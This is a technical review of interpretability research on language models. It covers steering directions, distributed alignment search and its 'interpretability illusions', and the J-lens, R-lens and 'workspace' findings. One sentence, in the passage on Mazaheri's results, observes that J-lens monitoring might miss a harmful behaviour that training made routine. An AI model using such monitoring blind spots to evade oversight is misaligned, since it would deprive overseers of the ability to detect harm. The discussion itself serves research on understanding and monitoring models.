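Dawlah and colleagues designed a test to distinguish a change in the model's interpretation of a sentence from a bias towards a word. They gave the model a sentence about a doctor and a nurse, followed by a question about who had treated someone, and steered it along a direction for "the doctor is the one acting".

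Suppose the log-odds of answering "doctor" are 3 when the doctor did the treating and −3 when the nurse did, a gap of 6. If steering only favours the word "doctor", both log-odds might rise by 1, leaving the gap at 6. If steering changes the model's representation of who did the treating, the log-odds should rise more in the nurse case, and the gap should shrink.

On Gemma-3-12B, steering one way raised the log-odds by 0.94 and steering the other way lowered them by 0.99, while a random direction had almost no effect. These results met the usual standard, but the change in the gap was no larger than when steering along the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence. It was no larger on the other two models either, although on Qwen3.6-27B the steering didn't move the answers in the intended directions.

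The null result is limited evidence, because swapping "doctor" and "nurse", the team's check that such edits were strong enough, had failed. Ablation gave a positive result on one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, where removing the ten most active J-lens directions at the person's name reduced accuracy on who did what from 99% to 74%. Accuracy on a comparison question about professions fell much less, and removing random directions caused almost no loss specific to the who-did-what question. The model evidently used something in the J-lens directions to keep track of roles, even though steering along the fitted direction didn't show this.

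### Steering with learned directions

Probes and SAEs also provide directions for interventions. Adding an SAE feature's decoder vector to a model's activations can make the model write about the feature's concept, but *AxBench* found SAE features uncompetitive for both detection and steering. Shafran and colleagues' region centres also usually steered better than SAE features.

The difference of means often gives a usable steering vector because, with enough varied examples, it estimates how activations change when the concept is present. In Dawlah and colleagues' experiment, refitting it on resampled data gave noticeably different directions at the end of the sentence, and steering along them didn't change the answers. Directions computed from gradients were almost identical after resampling. The comparison slightly favoured the gradients, because the difference of means for Qwen used half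 as many examples.

Other researchers train a direction specifically to succeed in an intervention. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for a direction v along which copying information from one prompt to another changes the answer as intended. If h comes from the current prompt and h′ from the other, then

patched activation = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

DAS adjusts v until this operation, called *subspace patching*, has the desired effect. A large effect can therefore result from the search itself.

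### Pathways the model doesn't normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead. Their toy network turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x), then computes

output = 0 × first entry + 2 × second entry + 1 × third entry

The output is x, and the signal passes only through the third entry. The first entry varies but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0.

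If we now patch from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0) / √2, the patch adds half the difference in the first entry to each of the first two entries. This changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had copied the input, but the signal passed through the second entry, which the network doesn't otherwise use. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*.

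They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In one prompt, Mary and John go to the store, and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the correct next word is "Mary". They used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in an MLP's hidden activations and one in the residual stream. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model favored the wrong name on average.

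| What the patch copied | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% |
| MLP, learned direction without the part that the output weights ignore | 13.5% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% |
| Residual stream, gradient direction | 111.5% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% |

Copying one direction within the MLP activation removed almost half the preference for the correct answer, even though copying the whole activation slightly strengthened that preference. The researchers could find a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream directions passed their checks. A dormant pathway is less likely there because information from earlier components can't bypass the residual stream at that position.

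Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as ordinary facts about how networks distribute information. They also point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues argue that a partial effect still matters, because several components share the task and three such effects together could change the answer. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may have learned only to return one particular answer.

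Their other objection is to the check in the table's second row. When they applied it to the third entry of the toy network, which plainly carries the signal, only 20% of the effect remained. The figure is this low because they left the remaining part of the direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling that part to length 1, as subspace patching requires, restores the full effect, but it does the same for the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) / √2. The check therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in the toy network. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the output weights respond to 768 dimensions instead of one.

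*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares a direction's effect with the effect of copying the whole activation, which requires no training. It proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if other parts push the output in the opposite direction. On a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction just before the output had three times the effect of copying the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when DAS was trained to match the whole activation's effect instead of being rewarded for larger effects.

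### Do derivative-based directions have an unfair advantage?

A gradient points in the direction that changes an output most for a small step, so one might expect gradient-based directions to do well in any intervention test. Whether they do depends on the intervention. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, and let Δ be the difference between the activations on two prompts. For a direction d of length 1, the effects are approximately

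effect of steering by one unit = g · d

effect of patching = (g · d)(d · Δ)

A two-dimensional example from Tanyel and Ayvaz has g = (1, 1) and Δ = (1, 0), so that copying the whole activation has an effect of 1:

| Direction | Steering | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1 |
| Difference between the activations, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Halfway between them, (0.92, 0.38) | 1.31 | 1.21 |

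The gradient is by definition the best direction for steering. In patching, it does no better than the difference of means, and both have the same effect as patching the whole activation. A search for the direction with the largest patching effect would choose one that has a larger effect than the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove this for small changes when all the prompts share one gradient direction. The residual-stream results in GPT-2 fit this pattern, since patching the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation, while patching the gradient direction did not.

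Dawlah and colleagues computed their gradients from the same difference in scores that they later measured, which gave those directions an advantage at changing the answer. The J-lens has a similar advantage when the test is whether the model says the word itself. Yan and colleagues describe the lens as an approximate causal map from activations to expected future outputs, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the way it is built guarantees some connection with what the model says.

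The two-step questions are a fairer test, because the "ant" vector is computed from its effect on the word "ant", while the test measures the answer "6". The ablation comparison is less clear-cut, because KL divergence measures every change in the output and the averaged Jacobian tends to pick out directions with large downstream effects. This may account for some of the J-lens's twofold lead.

Tanyel and Ayvaz's result doesn't fully cover swaps either, because a swap writes "ant" at whatever strength "spider" had instead of copying the strength from a prompt about ants. A stricter test would copy the strengths of both J-lens directions from such a prompt and compare the effect with that of copying the whole activation. If copying the two directions had a larger effect, the excess would have to come from separating them from the rest of the activation.

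## What do the methods leave unread?

A method can find directions that the model uses and still miss most of what an activation contains. The J-lens accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations, though that small part strongly affects what the model reports and how it answers multi-step questions. The lens shows almost nothing that makes sense in roughly the first third of the model. Results from a modified lens from August 2026 suggest that those layers do contain something to read and that the J-lens misses it.

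### How much of an activation the J-lens covers

Adding a few J-lens vectors with positive weights can produce only some of the possible activations. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that can be produced this way the *J-space*. To find the part of an activation that lies in the J-space, they used sparse decomposition, which adds one J-lens vector at a time.

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so the researchers could have kept adding vectors until they had reconstructed almost the whole activation. To decide when to stop, they ran the same procedure with an equally large set of random directions. They counted a J-lens vector as active only if it improved the reconstruction more than the random direction added at the same step. For example, if the 25th J-lens vector explains another 0.20% of the variance and the 25th random direction explains 0.15%, the 25th vector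 counts. If the 26th vector explains 0.14% and the 26th random direction explains 0.15%, the count is 25.

By this rule, the count was close to zero in the first third of Sonnet 4.5 and had a median of about 25 between 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues call this range the *workspace*, after a theory of human consciousness in which many brain processes share a small stock of information.

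They then measured how much more variance the active vectors explained than the same number of random directions. For example, if 25 J-lens vectors explained 14% and 25 random directions explained 6%, the J-space's share would be 8%. The actual share never exceeded 10%.

SAEs leave much less unexplained. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2 left 11% to 17% of the variance unexplained, and Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained ones for Gemma-2-2B left about 15%. But SAEs are trained to minimise this error, these SAEs used about 60 to 320 features at a time, and nobody subtracted a random baseline from their scores. An SAE feature also counts towards the explained variance whether or not anyone can interpret it, whereas every J-lens vector comes with a token.

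The 25 active vectors may not represent 25 separate concepts. To estimate how many concepts fit, Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of the words were in the J-lens's top 25. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read appeared somewhere in the workspace, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared once the model had read the first few, including words it had not read yet. The model was apparently representing the category, which takes many vectors. When a list switched from animals to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals.

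The decomposition can also miss a concept that a ranked list shows. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, tracked known concepts in Qwen3.6-27B and found that their weight in the decomposition was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. The correlation between a concept's weight and its rank in the J-lens was only 0.24. The weight may sometimes go to a near-synonym instead, as it went to "spider" rather than "spiders" in the earlier example.

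### Why a small share can matter

Variance measures how much activations differ from one another, not how strongly those differences affect later layers. Suppose an activation has two entries, with variances of 93 and 7, and the next layer uses only the second. That entry has 7% of the variance but determines that layer's whole output.

Later layers respond strongly to J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues fed individual unit vectors into the next layer's MLP and measured the *gain*, which is the size of the MLP's output divided by its size for random directions. The gain rose to about 10 for J-lens vectors in the workspace but stayed near 1 for the output vectors of neurons.

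A component with 7% of an activation's squared length has about 26% of its length. If the MLP had a gain of 10 for that component and 1 for everything else, it would respond about 2.7 times as strongly to the component as to the rest. This estimate is rough because an MLP is nonlinear, so its response to one direction depends on what else is in the activation.

A more direct test splits a concept's direction into its J-space part and the remainder, then checks which part changes the model's output. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. To get each item's direction, the researchers took the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" that item and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. A combination of 16 J-lens vectors captured a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance in these directions. The researchers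 then used either part of the direction to swap the model's chosen item for another.

The other experiment used 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step. To build a probe for an intermediate concept such as China, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average across all the concepts. The J-space part, this time made from 25 vectors, typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance.

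| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | Two-step answer matches the new concept |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | No effect | 6% |

In the first experiment, all the changes had the same size. The J-space part has 6% to 7% of the variance, and so about a quarter of the full direction's length, which means the researchers had to enlarge it about fourfold to match. The result shows that the J-space part has more effect at equal strength, but not how much each part contributes in its natural proportion. The two-step questions are again the fairer test, since the swapped concept is not the answer.

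Swapping the remainder succeeded 28% of the time, but success fell to 6% when the researchers repeated the swap while holding the concept's J-space components at their original values in later layers. The remainder therefore apparently works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space, rather than through reasoning outside it. But if the 25 vectors for "China" included one for "Beijing", holding them fixed would also have blocked the answer to a question about the capital, which could account for some of the drop.

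### What happens outside the J-space

The model can still do many tasks when the J-space contains the wrong information. After the swap of "Spanish" for "French" described earlier, it still continued the passage in Spanish and detected when a French sentence had been inserted. Across eight passages, the J-lens showed the name of the language about as often in these tasks as in the ones where the swap changed the answer.

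Breaking lines at the right width is a clearer case, because the relevant number doesn't appear in the J-lens at all. Gurnee and colleagues replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties. The model's answer changed from 46 to 65 when they asked how long a line was, and from F to S when they asked for the first letter of the count. But the model still broke the line at the same point. The results were similar across eleven passages.

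Arithmetic can also happen partly outside the J-space. For (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, the researchers traced which J-lens vectors influenced one another from layer to layer. The number 21 appeared in the trace already computed, and swapping the vectors for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer. The next step was easier to see, because swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Most of the influence on the output passed through the part of the activations that the J-lens vectors don't explain, so the trace was much less complete than one built from a learned dictionary.

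Gurnee and colleagues propose that the model needs the J-space when it has to pass information to whatever operation the prompt calls for, but not for routine processing, which they call *automatic*. They can't yet predict which tasks need it. When they removed the most active J-lens vectors, the model could still extract answers from a passage and judge whether sentences were grammatical, but its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. They suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't need the J-space, in which case calling a task automatic wouldn't explain why it can be done without the J-space.

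A linear probe can read some of what the J-lens misses. A sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens's list. The reverse happened when the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python. The word "python" rose in the J-lens, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly changed. Real examples of four such properties, by contrast, moved the probes by three to six standard deviations.

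Mazaheri found a similar split by giving Qwen3.6-27B the same passage with different instructions. A single probe could identify the passage's language whether or not the task required it. Its accuracy ranged from 57.5% on a task that didn't need the language to 80.8% when the model had to name it, compared with 9% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The J-lens ranked the language's name higher when the task required it. A word may therefore be absent from the J-lens only because the current task doesn't require it. Monitoring with the J-lens might miss a harmful behaviour that training had made routine.

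### What the J-lens misses within the workspace

SAE features give another estimate of how much of the model's information the J-lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues computed the J-lens scores of each feature's decoder vector and measured their *kurtosis*, which is high when a few tokens score far above the rest. One high-kurtosis feature responded to numerical limits and ranges, and its top tokens included "limits" and "Limit". Low-kurtosis features tended to track details such as the loop variable in a piece of code or the first digit of a page range in a citation.

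Some features had high kurtosis only because they made the model output a particular token next. With those excluded, the share of features aligned with the J-space peaked at about 15%. That figure depends on the kurtosis cutoff and on the SAE, which may have merged concepts inside the J-space with information outside it.

The next MLP amplified the best-aligned features most. In the early workspace layers, the top 1% of features by kurtosis had an even higher gain than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the J-lens only approximates the directions the model uses, because each of its vectors has to correspond to a single token. The comparison is a little uneven, since the features were a selected 1%, while the sample of J-lens vectors presumably included some for obscure word fragments. Still, it is hard to see how those features could have a higher gain if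 J-lens vectors were the model's own directions for the same concepts.

Nanda also considers the J-lens an approximation and expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts, along with many more unimportant ones. His team found an example of how much the J-lens depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, such as 什么意思 ("what meaning") and 这句话 ("this sentence"). These tokens appeared in the J-lens on ambiguous text, for example after a line that could have been prose or poetry. Steering the model away from them made it worse at working out the context. Nanda suspects that other models represent something similar that the J-lens can't show because their vocabularies have no token for it. The results are preliminary, and the steering may have harmed the model in other ways.

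### Are the early layers empty?

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the unreadable lists before layer 38. The early layers may do only low-level processing, such as parsing, which produces nothing the model could put into words. Or they may contain nameable concepts in a form that the J-lens can't read, because its matrix has to stand in for almost the entire network.

Most signs of a boundary near layer 38 come from the J-lens, so the researchers also looked for one without it. They used sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country name, and replaced that country's starting vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors. As they changed the proportions, activations in the early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other, but from around layer 38 the activations stayed near one country and then jumped to the other.

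The network therefore does treat information differently from about that depth, but this isn't evidence that the earlier layers contain no information about concepts. The early activations reflected both countries, and when the input was a single country, its name began to appear in the J-lens after only a few layers.

An unsuitable target can also make a layer appear to contain no concepts. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times. A J-lens aimed at the end of the last pass showed punctuation throughout the first three. With a separate lens aimed at the end of each pass, concepts were visible from the second pass onwards.

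Ordinary transformers don't have these repeated passes, and a lens can be useful even over a long distance. On Qwen3.6-27B, a lens spanning 39 layers matched the model's top token only 2% of the time, but it could read "Italy" from a prompt about the country shaped like a boot. Wang and Reid explain that most of the average Jacobian cancels out over long distances, while a few concept directions remain.

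The J-lens can work from the first layer. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) studied adapters, which convert an image into vectors that a language model takes as input in place of token vectors. With one adapter, the J-lens distinguished pictures of dogs from pictures of cats at every depth, while the logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50. The same test on three Qwen models found no comparable early signal, so the result may depend on how a particular adapter encodes images.

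The position where a lens is applied also matters. In Mazaheri's experiments, the language of the passage became readable at the answer position around layer 39 of 64, mainly because attention moved it there. Before that layer, a lens applied at the answer position could find nothing even if the information was present elsewhere in the prompt.

### The R-lens

In August 2026, a group that included members of Nanda's team published the R-lens, a version of the J-lens meant to work better in early layers. They suspected that errors build up as the backward pass goes through more layers. The R-lens uses the same recipe as the J-lens, with three changes to the backward pass:

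1. **Normalisation.** The model divides an activation by its overall size. An ordinary derivative includes the effect of changing that size, but the R-lens treats it as constant.
2. **Activation function.** For a function such as x · σ(x), the R-lens holds σ fixed, as Golden's method does.
3. **Gates.** Many MLPs multiply the outputs of two branches. If these are 3 and 4, the product is 12. The ordinary derivatives are 4 for the first branch and 3 for the second, and multiplying each by its own branch's output gives 12 + 12 = 24. The R-lens halves both derivatives, so the total is 12.

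The changes add almost no computation and do not alter attention. In mixture-of-experts models, the researchers also held the choice of experts fixed. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* points out that the R-lens uses the same activations, vocabulary and output step, so it changes only which directions stand out.

The researchers compared the lenses by pass@10, averaged over layers. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest ordinary model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model. It did better on all the others, both in the first half of the layers and overall, and its lead grew with model size. The lead was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

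Some concepts appeared much earlier, and the J-lens missed others at the same token:

| Token | Concept | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | Japan | Layer 2 | Layer 14 |
| "Jordan", after "Michael" | basketball | Layer 4 | Layer 20 |
| "aganst" | against | First place at layer 4 | Never found |
| "Verona" | Italy | First place around layer 5 | Below 1,000th place |

Most concepts also appear in later layers, where the J-lens can find them. The R-lens is therefore more useful for following a computation through the network than for checking whether a concept appears at all.

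The researchers also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept on 30 two-step questions. Removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction, except on the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the researchers changed only the first half of the layers.

The R-lens also consistently came closer than the J-lens to the rough limit set by the linear probes described earlier, and for landmarks it showed the concept before the probes became accurate. This is possible because a probe counted as accurate only at 99% or above, while the lens only had to find the right concept on one question.

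### What an early reading means

The R-lens paper concludes that it is "clearly false" that early layers contain nothing verbalizable. Its results do refute the strong version of that view, at least for the larger models, because a linear readout finds relevant words in those layers and removing the corresponding directions makes the model's answers worse.

It is less certain that the model has already computed "Japan" by layer 2. The activation at "sushi" certainly represents sushi, and later layers often connect sushi with Japan, so a lens that summarises those layers could label the sushi direction "Japan" before the model has made the connection. The R-lens may be more prone to this than the J-lens. Fixing σ and halving the gates makes its slopes reproduce an MLP's output instead of how that output would change, so the slopes could include more of what the later layers look up.

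The ablations don't rule this out, since removing a direction that mostly represents sushi would also prevent the model from answering. A better test would find the early "Japan" direction using questions about sushi, then swap it for another country's direction in questions that imply Japan through haiku or Mount Fuji. If the direction represents sushi, the swap should fail.

Reading a concept in an early layer does not show that the workspace begins there. The evidence for a workspace in the middle layers is that the model can report a concept and use it in different tasks, and that later components respond strongly to it. In Qwen3.6-27B, the next MLP amplified R-lens and J-lens directions by similar amounts at each depth. This amplification was much greater than that of a typical neuron's output only in the later workspace layers. A linear readout can identify concepts in the early layers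 of larger models, but there is no evidence yet that the models can use them as flexibly as concepts in their middle layers.
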